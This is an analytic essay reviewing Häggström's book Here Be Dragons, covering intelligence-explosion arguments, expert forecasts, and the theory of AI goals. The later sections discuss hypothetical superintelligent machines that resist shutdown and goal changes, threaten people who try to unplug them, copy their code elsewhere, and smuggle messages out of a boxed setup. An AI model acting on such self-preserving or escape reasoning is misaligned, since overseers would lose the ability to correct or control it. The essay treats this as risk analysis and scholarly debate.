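# Olle Häggström's Here Be Dragons (2016) on the intelligence explosion and the risk from AI

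## The book and its case for studying dangerous technologies

*Here Be Dragons: Science, Technology and the Future of Humanity*, by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, surveys technologies that could transform human life or end it. Oxford University Press published it in January 2016. One of its ten chapters is devoted to artificial intelligence (AI).

Häggström is professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg and a member of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. He became known for his work in probability theory, especially percolation, the study of how connected paths form in random networks. For years he also ran a combative blog, first about religion and rationality, then climate change, and eventually AI. In a review that Häggström quoted in a round-up of early reactions, the computer scientist Devdatt Dubhashi saw the book as the culmination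 of that second career and welcomed the "metamorphosis".

The title is a phrase that medieval mapmakers are said to have written across regions they did not know, though they hardly ever did. In *Harbingers of Doom* (2016), a ten-part critique of the book on Debunking Denialism, the Swedish blogger Emil Karlsson points out that only two globes bear the phrase, both from around 1500, and one is probably a cast of the other. Häggström's dragons are existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Lars Bergström (2016), reviewing *Here Be Dragons* in *Filosofisk tidskrift*, explains that asteroids, natural pandemics and huge volcanic eruptions would threaten us whatever we did. We create other risks ourselves, such as nuclear war, engineered pathogens and machines that enslave or exterminate their makers.

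AI is therefore only one of the book's subjects. One chapter covers climate change and geoengineering, the deliberate manipulation of the climate. Häggström is wary of a scheme to cool the planet by spraying sulphur dioxide into the air, because the spraying would have to continue for decades or centuries and temperatures would rise sharply if it stopped. Another chapter covers genetic and pharmaceutical enhancement of human beings, along with mind uploading, the idea of copying a person's mind into a computer. Nanotechnology and the search for extraterrestrials each have a chapter. Even the chapter on computers begins with Georg Cantor's infinite sets and Alan Turing's theory of computation, then turns to automation and unemployment before reaching machines cleverer than people at about page 101.

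### What research policy leaves out

Häggström challenges the assumption that scientific progress is good and that more of it is better. In *Let us not run blindfolded into the minefield of future technologies*, a post on the publisher's blog that appeared alongside the book, he attributed this view to the public, universities, funding agencies and government ministries. He wanted people to work out which technologies to pursue eagerly, which to approach with care and which to leave alone, and he suggested that an international panel like the one on climate change might help. He thought halting science was neither attractive nor possible, and said he still loved knowledge for its own sake.

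On pages 7 and 8 of the book, Häggström attacks the Swedish Research Council for funding projects on "quality" alone. In a passage that Karlsson quotes, he writes that ignoring whether research serves a bright future for humanity "seems like negligence bordering on insanity". Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, offered a supporting anecdote in his review of the book. British funding agencies had begun to score research on its impact, and their representatives, on a visit to Oxford, did not respond when someone asked whether the impact had to be positive.

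Karlsson has two objections. The first is that the council uses four criteria: scientific quality, originality, the merits of the applicants and feasibility. This corrects a factual slip, but Häggström's point still holds, because none of the four covers whether a result would do good or harm. The second objection is stronger. Basic research often has benefits nobody planned (Karlsson cites space research that ended up improving cancer screening), and if funders cannot foresee benefits, it is fair to wonder how they would foresee harms.

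Häggström argues that people should study dangerous technologies far more than they do. Bergström considers this the book's main message, and it is the first recommendation in the last chapter, where Häggström asks for substantially more money for research on the future. He also wants a ban on sending messages to extraterrestrials. He thinks a blanket ban on AI would be unreasonable, and asks researchers to shift their effort from making systems more capable to making them safe.

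### Probabilities for events without precedent

Nobody has a table of how often civilisations destroy themselves. Frequentist statistics, which treats a probability as a rate over many repetitions, has little to work with here, because a species can die out only once. Bayesian statistics treats a probability as a degree of belief. A reasoner starts with a prior probability and revises it according to how well the evidence fits each hypothesis:

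posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a piece of evidence is ten times as likely if a technology is dangerous as if it is safe. Someone who initially gave danger a probability of 1 in 1,000 would raise it to about 1 in 100, while someone who began at 1 in 10 would raise it to slightly better than even. Both reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but their estimates still differ by a factor of about fifty. Sandberg, who is sympathetic to the book, warned that arguments about unprecedented events are "terribly sensitive to prior assumptions".

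Häggström nevertheless holds, on pages 161 to 163, that decision makers need probabilities. Bergström replies that decision theorists have proposed ways to choose without them. One such rule, maximin, is to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This doesn't help when every option carries some chance of extinction, because the worst outcomes are then all the same. Bergström does approve of the distinction Häggström draws on page 165 between "fully rational" and "practical" Bayesianism. The practical version keeps the method but relaxes demands that are unrealistic for human decision makers, so that people can use rough probabilities when they have nothing better.

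Karlsson argues that the prior should be tiny, because every prediction of the end of the world that has come due has failed, and that Häggström should give a reason for choosing 10 per cent over, say, 10⁻²⁰. That record is good evidence that prophets are unreliable, but it is weaker evidence against extinction than it looks, because no one would have survived to record a correct prediction. Still, it is fair to ask for a reason, and Häggström does not try to supply one by a shortcut. He spends a whole chapter arguing against the "Doomsday argument", which purports to show by statistics alone that humanity's end is probably near.

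### Small chances of enormous losses

To explain why extinction should get special attention when so many smaller disasters are more likely, Häggström takes up an argument from the philosopher Derek Parfit (p. 237). Parfit compared three outcomes: everyone lives, 1 per cent of humanity survives, or nobody survives. He considered the gap between the last two much bigger than the gap between the first two, because a surviving 1 per cent could have descendants for a very long time. Most people would probably put the bigger gap between the first two.

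This depends on how much future lives count. Economists commonly discount the future, which has a drastic effect over long periods. At 5 per cent a year, a benefit a century away is worth about 0.6 per cent of what it would be worth today. Häggström dislikes applying discounting to human welfare, but he also sees that without any discounting, people now alive might have to give up almost everything for future generations. Bergström finds him wavering between the two positions.

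The arithmetic of expected loss is simple. Multiply the probability of a disaster by the number of lives it would cost. Häggström gave a worked case years later in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). If releasing a product has one chance in a million of killing all 8 billion people, then

10⁻⁶ × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000 expected deaths.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work Häggström relies on for much of his account of AI, also counts people who would never be born. He cautiously estimates 10¹⁶ potential future lives on Earth. Using that number instead of the 8 billion gives an expected loss of 10 billion lives.

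Häggström tests this reasoning in the book with an example that Karlsson recounts in Debunking Denialism. The American president learns that there is a one-in-a-million chance that a lunatic somewhere in Germany will set off a doomsday device. Bombing the whole country would prevent it. Bostrom's figures favor bombing, since the 10 billion expected lives saved far outnumber Germany's population of about 80 million. Häggström would not drop the bombs, because he says there are things one must not do, whatever the calculation shows. He still uses expected value as a guide, but does not offer an exact rule for when to set it aside.

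Critics compared this reasoning to Pascal's Wager, Blaise Pascal's argument that a person who cannot tell whether God exists should bet on belief because the possible reward is infinite. Häggström rejects the comparison in the title of section 10.4, and the Gothenburg philosopher Christian Munthe (2019), in *The Black Hole Challenge*, disputes each of his reasons. Häggström points out that Pascal's bet recommends nothing in particular, since different possible gods would make conflicting demands. Munthe answers that different possible catastrophes do the same. Häggström says that the probabilities behind religious doctrines have much weaker support than those behind existential risks. Munthe replies that any cut-off for "too poorly supported" is arbitrary. Häggström also says that he is asking only for a moderate amount of research, and Munthe asks what justifies stopping there. Munthe argues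 that if extinction is so bad that even a vague possibility of it demands attention, each such possibility would take up all the money and time available for anything else, like the black hole of his title.

Munthe is right that modesty needs a justification, and Häggström has not given a complete one. But Häggström's point about evidence is better than Munthe allows, because researchers can study machines and revise their estimates, while nobody can run an experiment on hell. Häggström also insists that an unknown probability need not be small. Karlsson correctly replies that Pascal too regarded the probability as unknown, but the size of the risk still matters. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is several per cent, ordinary prudence is reason enough to work on it, without Pascal's argument. If the chance is one in a billion, Munthe's black hole is a serious problem.

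### What counts as intelligence

Programs that beat people at chess or arithmetic are narrow AI, which means each does one kind of task. Häggström is concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to solve problems across many domains at about human level or above. Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. An intelligence explosion is a very rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by machines taking over the work of improving machines.

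Turing had proposed testing a machine's intelligence by whether it could pass for a human in a text conversation. On page 103, Häggström rejects passing this test as either a necessary or a sufficient condition for intelligence. The obvious argument against its being necessary is that a machine could be brilliant at most things and still give itself away. He cites chatbots going back to Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA as evidence that passing is not sufficient. In a passage that Debunking Denialism reproduces, he writes that these have sometimes fooled gullible judges with "a collection of cheap tricks", such as canned sentences triggered by certain key words.

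Karlsson thinks this contradicts an earlier chapter, where Häggström dismisses John Searle's "Chinese room" thought experiment. In it, a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following written rules, and Searle concluded that following rules is not understanding. Karlsson reads Häggström's remark about cheap tricks as the same objection. But ELIZA, unlike Searle's room, did not answer every question well, and one can criticize a program for its failures without a theory of understanding.

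In place of the test, Häggström defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization" (p. 104). To optimise is to find ways of bringing about outcomes that rank high by some standard. An intelligent agent does this in many fields, without wasting much time or effort. The definition does not mention consciousness, which suits a book about danger, because a machine could do harm whether or not it felt anything.

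Karlsson asks whether someone who excels in a single domain is then unintelligent, and why solving problems in many domains should not be enough, without any mention of optimisation. The first question matters less than it seems to, because Häggström needs a word for the kind of ability that could threaten humanity, and a chess program does not have it. The choice of "optimisation" does matter, because it presents intelligence from the start as the pursuit of goals, and Häggström's later argument about what a machine with that ability would do depends on this.

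Bergström finds the definition reasonable but prefers one by the psychologist Steven Pinker, also in the book, in which intelligence is the use of *novel* means to reach a goal. He doubts that a program can do this. In his example, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, might choose a move that nobody had played before but would not think of poisoning Kasparov's coffee, because it only follows its program. This describes Deep Blue well but is a weak argument about computers in general, since a program can specify how a machine searches without specifying what it finds.

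### The first reviews

Early reviews were mostly favourable. Jonathon Keats in *New Scientist* called the book "an essential provocation". Stephen Cave in the *Financial Times* liked that Häggström did not say how things would turn out, and described the future as "an uncharted land in which there might be monsters". The probabilist David Aldous gave the book five stars on Amazon and compared its style to "a kind of erudite blog". Häggström disclosed that Aldous and the bloggers who reviewed it ranged from good friends to passing acquaintances, but that he had not known the newspaper and magazine reviewers. Sandberg disclosed that the book discusses several of his papers. Even Karlsson, after attacking the book in nine instalments, concluded in *Debunking Denialism* that it was decent and well worth reading, though far too credulous about the futurists Häggström admires. He highly praised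 the chapters on climate and the Doomsday argument.

The most specific complaint came from the economist Robin Hanson, in a blog post also titled *Here Be Dragons*. Hanson had spent two decades working out the economics of a world in which companies can copy uploaded minds cheaply. In Häggström's summary of that world, trillions of uploads work for subsistence wages, including short-lived copies that work for a few hours and then cease to exist. Häggström says Hanson assumes that hardware prices will keep falling exponentially. Hanson replied that he needs only for hardware to become cheap enough at some point that an upload costs much less than a human worker. The upload population then soars, he argued, because factories can produce hardware worth as much as themselves within months.

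He also denied ever proposing to keep uploads happy by "cheap artificial stimulation of their pleasure center". His uploads would have demanding work, splendid virtual surroundings and no hunger or disease. He argued that short-lived copies need not revolt, because a mind could ask itself beforehand whether it would be willing to do the task as the copy, and decline to split if not.

Häggström had advised readers to take the scenario with a grain of salt, "or a full bushel", because it relies on many questionable assumptions that are far from anything economists have tested. Hanson replied that the same could be said of any theory about things not yet seen. In his round-up of reviews, Häggström conceded that the complaint was partly justified but did not say which part. Hanson seems to have the stronger argument on the hardware assumption and the pleasure centres, but his last reply applies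 equally to every forecast Häggström makes about superintelligent machines.

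## Whether and when an intelligence explosion might happen

The idea of an intelligence explosion dates from 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on early computers, argued that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would therefore design better machines than people can, and those machines would design better ones still. For this to happen, intelligence above the human level must be possible, people must build a machine that roughly reaches their own level, and the improvements such machines make must keep leading to further improvements.

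Häggström spends little time on whether intelligence greater than ours is possible. On page 101 he calls it "anthropo-hubristic and insane" to believe that human intelligence is the highest that anything in the universe could achieve. Karlsson agrees with him in Debunking Denialism, but adds that the path computers are on may peak no higher than human intelligence, or only slightly higher. Karlsson is right that the premise has limited force, since it removes a reason for ruling out superintelligence but gives no reason to expect it.

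### Reaching human level

Bergström reports that Häggström thinks people will be able to build machines at least as intelligent as themselves, and that this may very well happen this century (p. 101). Karlsson quotes him as writing on page 107 that "there is a good chance it may happen within a century". Both reviewers discuss the chapter with page references, but neither reports that Häggström gives a percentage or a year for human-level machines or for an explosion. On his publisher's blog, Häggström placed the loss of human control "in the longer run", again without a date. "A good chance" could mean 30 per cent or 80, which is oddly vague for a book in which he tells decision makers they need probabilities.

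One of his reasons comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. Evolution produced human intelligence without any planning, so programmers might produce it by breeding programs, repeatedly keeping the best performers and varying them. Karlsson objects that plant breeders succeed because they select for one or two visible traits, and because a plant can tolerate stray changes to its genes. Tightly written code may not tolerate such changes, and programmers may be unable to combine good features from different lines of programs. This objection doesn't show that the method must fail, but it is a fair point about how long the method would take and what it would cost. Chalmers's argument alone therefore can't support the "within a century" claim.

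Häggström also appeals to surveys of experts. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a poll larger than any of the earlier ones they describe. In 2012 and 2013 they sent four groups a short online questionnaire about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of such a machine. They also estimated how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years of its arrival, and within 30. The table gives the medians.

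| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Superintelligence within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 60% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 90% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 55% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% |
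| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 75% |

The median probability given to superintelligence within two years, which is closer to an explosion, was 10 per cent overall and 5 per cent among the most-cited authors. On average, respondents gave an 18 per cent probability that the long-run result would be an existential catastrophe. The average was 8 per cent among the most-cited authors and 24 per cent among the AGI conference-goers.

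Two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom organised or hosted, and the AGI group had gathered because they thought the field should pursue general intelligence. The medians also leave out the 28 people who said the probability would never reach 90 per cent. Still, the most-cited authors, who had no such connection, put the 50 per cent date only ten years later than the AGI group did. The survey is decent evidence that human-level AI this century was a respectable opinion among researchers, but much weaker evidence that the opinion was correct.

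### The toy model

On page 108, Häggström illustrates "why one might expect something that deserves being called an intelligence explosion" with a toy model that Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, devised as a teenager in 1996. The model starts from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and assumes that computing speed doubles at the same rate.

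In Yudkowsky's original version, machines of human ability take over the research at a time when each doubling of speed needs two years of work. After two years they have doubled the speed of computers. Since they run on those computers, they now think twice as fast, and they finish the next two years' worth of work in one year. The following doubling takes six months, and the one after that three:

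2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Everything after the first term is a half-size copy of the whole series, so the total T satisfies T = 2 + T/2, and T = 4. After ten doublings, the machines would run 1,024 times as fast as at the start, and about a day and a half of the four years would remain.

No real computer could become infinitely fast. The model's smooth acceleration also depends on every doubling needing the same amount of work. If each doubling needed twice as much work as the last, the faster thinking would only offset the extra work, and speed would keep doubling every two years.

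Häggström knew the model was weak. In *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* (2013), he admitted that he had often used it with newcomers and had come to think this might be "a pedagogical mistake", because an intelligent layman could easily find good arguments against it and leave believing he had refuted the whole idea. Even Yudkowsky had distanced himself from it. He thought it naive to extrapolate Moore's law indefinitely, and expected better software to matter more than better chips. He also pointed out that a machine that needed more hardware might take over poorly protected computers on the internet. In a comment on his blog later that month, Häggström called the model "extremely idealized and oversimplified". It is puzzling that he gave it such a prominent place in the book two years later.

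### Returns on cognitive investment

A better question is how much further improvement a gain in intelligence yields when someone puts it back into improving intelligence. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called this the return on cognitive reinvestment and borrowed a symbol for it from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons that result from one neutron. Applied to intelligence, and with k held constant for simplicity, one unit of improvement leads to k more units, which lead to k² more, and so on. For k below 1 the total is

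1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

Suppose each round of improvement adds k times as much as the one before. If the first round adds 1 unit, the total approaches 2 units when k = 0.5, 10 when k = 0.9, and 100 when k = 0.99. At k = 1 the total grows without limit, and above 1 each round also adds more than the last. A small error in estimating k can therefore cause a large error in the predicted outcome, and nobody had measured k for machines that improve themselves.

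The formula also leaves out time. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first man-made nuclear chain reaction with k at 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose so slowly because a small share of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. Yudkowsky notes that if the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had alone given the same k, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. A machine that had to wait for new chip factories would be like Fermi's pile, but a machine that could rewrite its own software would avoid that delay.

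Yudkowsky sketches a case for each possibility. The returns may dwindle, because many computing problems demand exponentially more effort for each equal step forward and researchers make the easy discoveries first. They may stay slightly above 1, as they seem to have done in the world economy during decades of roughly exponential growth. Machines would then speed growth up gradually, a view he attributes to Hanson. Or the returns may be far above 1. His evidence for this is that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. People have also never been able to use the gains from science to give themselves bigger or faster brains, whereas a machine could. In a footnote he calls his version of the evolutionary argument "incredibly oversimplified".

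Against Yudkowsky, Hanson offered the word processor as a counterexample. Writing is part of research, so a better word processor should help people develop a still better one, but no explosion followed. Häggström suggested that writing might be 2 per cent of research and the thinking inside an AI's "brain" 90 per cent. He then asked whether this difference mattered as much as it seemed to, since the remaining 10 per cent would eventually become the bottleneck. Perhaps a cleverer machine would find ways to speed up that part too, but then why couldn't word processors do the same? He was not sure that Yudkowsky had an adequate answer. He found Yudkowsky somewhat more convincing in the debate as a whole, but on the question of who was right he wrote "I don't know".

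### The argument with David Sumpter

In October 2013 Häggström invited David Sumpter, professor of applied mathematics at Uppsala University, to explain on his blog why he was so unimpressed. Sumpter (2013), in *Why "intelligence explosion" and many other futurist arguments are nonsense*, imagined a Mesopotamian 5,000 years ago who sees a chariot roll past and predicts cars, aircraft and bombs that destroy cities. The neighbours call this nonsense and tell him to bring in the harvest. Sumpter sides with the neighbours, even though the man is right, because a passing chariot is decent evidence that somebody could build a four-wheeled wagon but no evidence for flying bombs. Sumpter used "nonsense" to mean a model with a very low probability given the data. He recommended work on questions such as whether a human-sized robot could walk for two minutes in a light wind without falling over.

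Häggström (2013) replied the next day in *No nonsense*. He said he was not trying to show that an explosion was likely, because he was "agnostic" about that. He took Sumpter to be claiming that the question was unscientific and that an explosion was very unlikely, and he rejected both claims.

In 2013, nobody could directly test either the hypothesis that an intelligence explosion will happen around 2100 or a forecast of the climate in 2100. But climate scientists deduce their forecasts from things they can test, such as the greenhouse effect and the carbon cycle. Häggström thought that people studying an intelligence explosion could do the same with Moore's law, the fact that nature has produced intelligence at least once, and research on human biases. He conceded that climate science stood on "incomparably" firmer ground.

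Häggström read Sumpter as arguing that because an intelligence explosion is many times harder to achieve than a robot that stays upright, it must be many times less probable. He answered with the Gothenburg half marathon, which he had finished in all 16 of his attempts. Running the full 21,097.5 metres is many times harder than running the first 500, but he put his chance of completing the race at about 0.97 and of completing the first 500 metres at about 0.995. One reader thought the example weak, since a half marathon is just 500 metres run 42 times, and suggested rockets instead. Robert Goddard could barely make a rocket fly straight in 1919, but that was no guide to how likely a moon landing was within 50 years.

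Sumpter replied in the comments that he had never said an explosion was unlikely, and that the half marathon supported his case. He argued that we can give a probability for Häggström finishing because we have a good model of how people run, tested on him and many others. We have no such model for an explosion. One could start from bioengineering, Moore's law or programs that play *Jeopardy!*, but each choice leads to models full of unknown quantities, only some of which predict an explosion. Sumpter added that Darwin spent five years sailing round the world collecting data before he sketched his tree of life, while writers on the intelligence explosion had gone straight to the theory.

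Häggström was right about probability, because something can be hard to do and still be likely to happen. But Sumpter's reply about models is better than his original post, and Häggström never really answered it, since he listed data that might inform a model but did not produce one. Still, if there is no model, then nobody knows the probability, and "nonsense" is a poor description of that. They agreed to disagree, and Häggström suggested that he was more willing to rely on deduction when the future of humanity might be at stake.

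According to Debunking Denialism, Häggström argues again on page 152 of the book that the study of an intelligence explosion is scientific because empirical data feed into it, and he again cites Moore's law first. Häggström (2017) mentions that the book's chapter on the nature of science also has two sections on Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that a scientific theory must be testable, meaning that observations could prove it false. Sandberg says the book's position is that people can analyse future technology using known facts and careful reasoning about probability, and that uncertain results can still help them to decide.

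### Moore's law, failed forecasts and sceptical experts

On page 97, Häggström calls Moore's law and similar trends "no more than nice pieces of curve-fitting" and warns that growth may slow well before it reaches any physical limit. Karlsson sees a crucial contradiction in Häggström's use of the same trend as evidence on page 152. In his closing instalment for Debunking Denialism, however, he praises Häggström for admitting the curve-fitting openly.

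Those two pages don't contradict each other. A trend can be evidence without being a law of nature, and Häggström had said in 2013 that none of his data implied an explosion by itself. The charge does apply to page 108, because the toy model works only if the doublings continue, which Häggström warns readers on page 97 not to assume. Karlsson also argues that chip makers made Moore's law come true by adopting it as a target. That matters more for the future than for the past, because the companies still had to find a way to hit the target but may stop paying for it.

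Häggström admits on pages 105 and 106 that people have been predicting human-level AI for decades and have always been wrong. He points to the progress of narrow AI as a reason to take newer forecasts more seriously. Karlsson compares this to ignoring every failed prediction of the Second Coming in favour of the latest one. The comparison is unfair, because computers did improve between the failed forecasts. Some experts were also more cautious. Müller and Bostrom cite a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists from the early 1970s, in which only about one in six expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years. At a conference in 2006, 41 per cent of those voting thought machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent thought it would take more than 50 years.

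Karlsson's stronger point is that knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at predicting it. Müller and Bostrom themselves warn that forecasts tend to fall about 25 years ahead, no matter when they are made, and their respondents' 50 per cent date was 27 or 28 years ahead.

According to Bergström's review, Häggström says on page 123 that most experts consider an intelligence explosion completely unrealistic. Commenting on the review in April 2016, Häggström replied that most of these people, in computer science, mathematics and physics, had never thought seriously about the question. That may well be true, and an offhand dismissal isn't worth much. But many of the researchers who filled in a four-question form about the year 2040 had probably not thought about it for long either. If Häggström discounts the experts who dismiss an explosion, he should also discount the surveys he cites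 for human-level AI.

### Thorstad's case against fast growth

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), a working paper by David Thorstad, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, is the most thorough attack on the idea of an intelligence explosion. It appeared after Häggström's book and responds to Chalmers and Bostrom, on both of whom Häggström relies. Thorstad is willing to grant that machines may approach human intelligence, but he denies that they would then improve themselves fast enough, for long enough, to surpass us by as much as we surpass mice.

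Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find because the easy ones are found first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014 only because the research effort behind each doubling grew about eighteenfold. This weakens an argument of Bostrom's, which models the rate of AI progress as the effort going into it divided by its "recalcitrance", meaning how hard the next improvement is. Bostrom proposes that recalcitrance falls as machines get cleverer, and cites Moore's law as roughly what one would see if effort had stayed constant. In his model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and becomes infinite at 18. Since effort did not stay constant, Thorstad is right that the history of chips doesn't support Bostrom's claim about recalcitrance.

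The same figure weakens Yudkowsky's toy model surprisingly little. An eighteen-fold rise over the 21 or so doublings in those 43 years means that each doubling took, on average, about 14 per cent more research than the last. If the machines face the same increase, each doubling takes 57 per cent as long as the one before, instead of 50 per cent, and the series adds up to about 4.7 years instead of 4.

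Bottlenecks are a bigger problem for the argument. Thorstad points out that if one-tenth of a process can't be sped up, the whole can never run more than ten times as fast. Häggström has the same worry about the remaining 10 per cent of research. In the toy model, each doubling would then take at least about ten weeks, however fast the machines could think, so speed would never become infinite, but it would still grow a thousandfold in under six years. Whether that counts as an explosion depends partly on how the word is defined, and the real bottlenecks (energy, mines, factories) could hold back much more than one-tenth of the process.

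A thousandfold gain in speed is also not a thousandfold gain in intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and Thorstad doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in Elo, the rating system for players. This is a good objection to inferring intelligence directly from hardware growth. The chess and Go example is less clear, though, because Elo compresses large differences. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by ten. Whether progress looks linear or explosive depends on the scale, and there is no agreed scale for intelligence.

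Chalmers had tried to get around this by arguing that any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Turing, who was only somewhat better at design than the average person, produced the computer, while the average person produced nothing comparable. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, and that many people cleverer than Turing designed no computers. He concludes that, without far better evidence, we should give the hypothesis a very low probability. That is a reasonable response to Bostrom's eighteen months, but it is harder to apply to Häggström, who gave no growth rate and had called himself agnostic. Häggström could accept most of Thorstad's objections and still want someone to find out what k is.

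## Why a superintelligent machine might be dangerous

A machine far cleverer than people would be dangerous only if it did things people did not want. To predict what it would do, Häggström uses a theory of machine goals (pp. 114–116) that he takes from the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro and from Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. In this theory, a goal is whatever outcome a machine uses to rank its possible actions.

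### Goals and means

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it serves another goal. In the book, according to Bergström, the programmer supplies the final goal, which then never changes, while the machine chooses its own instrumental goals. In a sentence that Debunking Denialism quotes, Häggström writes that even the cleverest being "will not do anything unless it has some passions", desires, goals or the like. Karlsson replies that people move about in their sleep without any of these. That is true, but taking over the world would require purposeful action.

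The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any final goal is compatible with almost any level of intelligence. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where nearly every point is a possible mind. One such mind's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a search for the best plan can serve any end. He borrows Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner.

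Bostrom allows for exceptions. A very simple system can't hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Karlsson's objection that a bacterium cannot have the goal of learning poetry falls under the first exception, so it doesn't refute the thesis. A more serious limit is that the thesis covers only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and people might never build some of the possible machines. Bostrom therefore adds that it would be easier to give a machine a simple goal, such as counting sand, than a human-like set of values.

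Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means. Omohundro called these means "basic drives" in 2008. A machine can't work towards its goal once it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its final goal, because it would then stop working for the old one. Greater intelligence, more hardware and more raw materials are useful for nearly any goal. Bostrom states the claim cautiously, saying that these means help with a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

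### From paperclips to catastrophe

On page 116, Häggström retells Bostrom's best-known example, in which somebody gives an AGI the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The machine compares plans by the number of clips each would produce, and finds that it can make more in the long run if it first improves its own design. It does so repeatedly until it is superintelligent. It then works out that people would try to stop it from using up everything they need to live, so it gets rid of them, though it doesn't hate anyone. After that it turns the Earth, and perhaps the whole solar system, into paperclips.

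Karlsson doubts that the machine would improve itself, because time spent on improvement is time not spent making paperclips. But suppose the machine can double its output by stopping production for a year. After two years it will have made as many paperclips as it would have without stopping, and from then on it will be ahead. Only a very impatient machine would refuse. The theory does not specify how patient the machine will be, so Karlsson has found a small gap in it.

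Häggström considers it terribly naive to expect people to control a superintelligence. Most people would first think of pulling the plug, but he suggests on pages 114 and 115 that the machine could threaten whoever tried with horrible punishment. Bergström answers that the threat is empty once the plug is out, and that if everything happened too fast for people to notice, the machine would not need threats. Bergström is right that this is a poor example. Häggström (2014) gives a better one in his review of *Superintelligence*, where he mentions that a machine could be expected to copy its code to other computers, which would leave no single plug to pull.

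Bergström also points out that a prisoner can be much cleverer than his jailer and still not get out, which shows that intelligence is not the same as power. But jailers don't usually ask their prisoners for advice, whereas people would build a superintelligence to use what it produced. Häggström (2021), in *Artificial general intelligence and the common sense argument*, suggested that a machine might not have to match people at everything to escape. His example was a program that had become superhuman at Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a maze. The program had apparently not learned that a box in a corner is stuck for good, which every human player soon notices. He saw no clear argument that taking over the world must be different. However, Sokoban has fixed rules, and a program can fail at it any number of times.

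Häggström had also studied an extremely strict prison, proposed by the philosopher Toby Ord, in which the machine may only answer yes-or-no questions and its keepers reset it after every answer. He concluded that the machine might in principle still smuggle out a dangerous message, but that nobody could say whether this would work in practice. This conclusion is much more modest than "terribly naive" and better supported.

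### Choosing a better goal

People could decline to build the paperclip machine, even if nobody could stop it. Making paperclips doesn't require superintelligence. Karlsson writes in Debunking Denialism that no reasonable programmer would let such a process run without limit. The programmer would cap the number of clips per day and the material the machine could use.

This is hard to dispute for paperclips, but a cap on output alone may not be enough. Suppose the machine's only goal is to have made exactly a million clips, and it assigns a probability of 99.9999 per cent to having done so. Another count would raise that probability slightly, and if the machine values nothing else, it has no reason to stop counting or to stop acquiring better equipment to count with. Karlsson's cap on materials would help, but programmers would have to get this limit right as well, and for a task such as curing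 diseases the right limit is much less obvious.

Goals that sound kind can also go wrong. A machine told to make us smile might paralyse our facial muscles in a permanent smile. Häggström takes this example from Bostrom, who calls the problem "perverse instantiation". Bostrom's "control problem" is how to give a machine suitable goals before it becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it would resist any change to them. In his review of Bostrom's book, Häggström accepted this analysis, warned that even a slight mistake might lead to complete disaster, and compared the book's possible importance to that of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*. The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, disputed that it is especially difficult to make a machine behave ethically.

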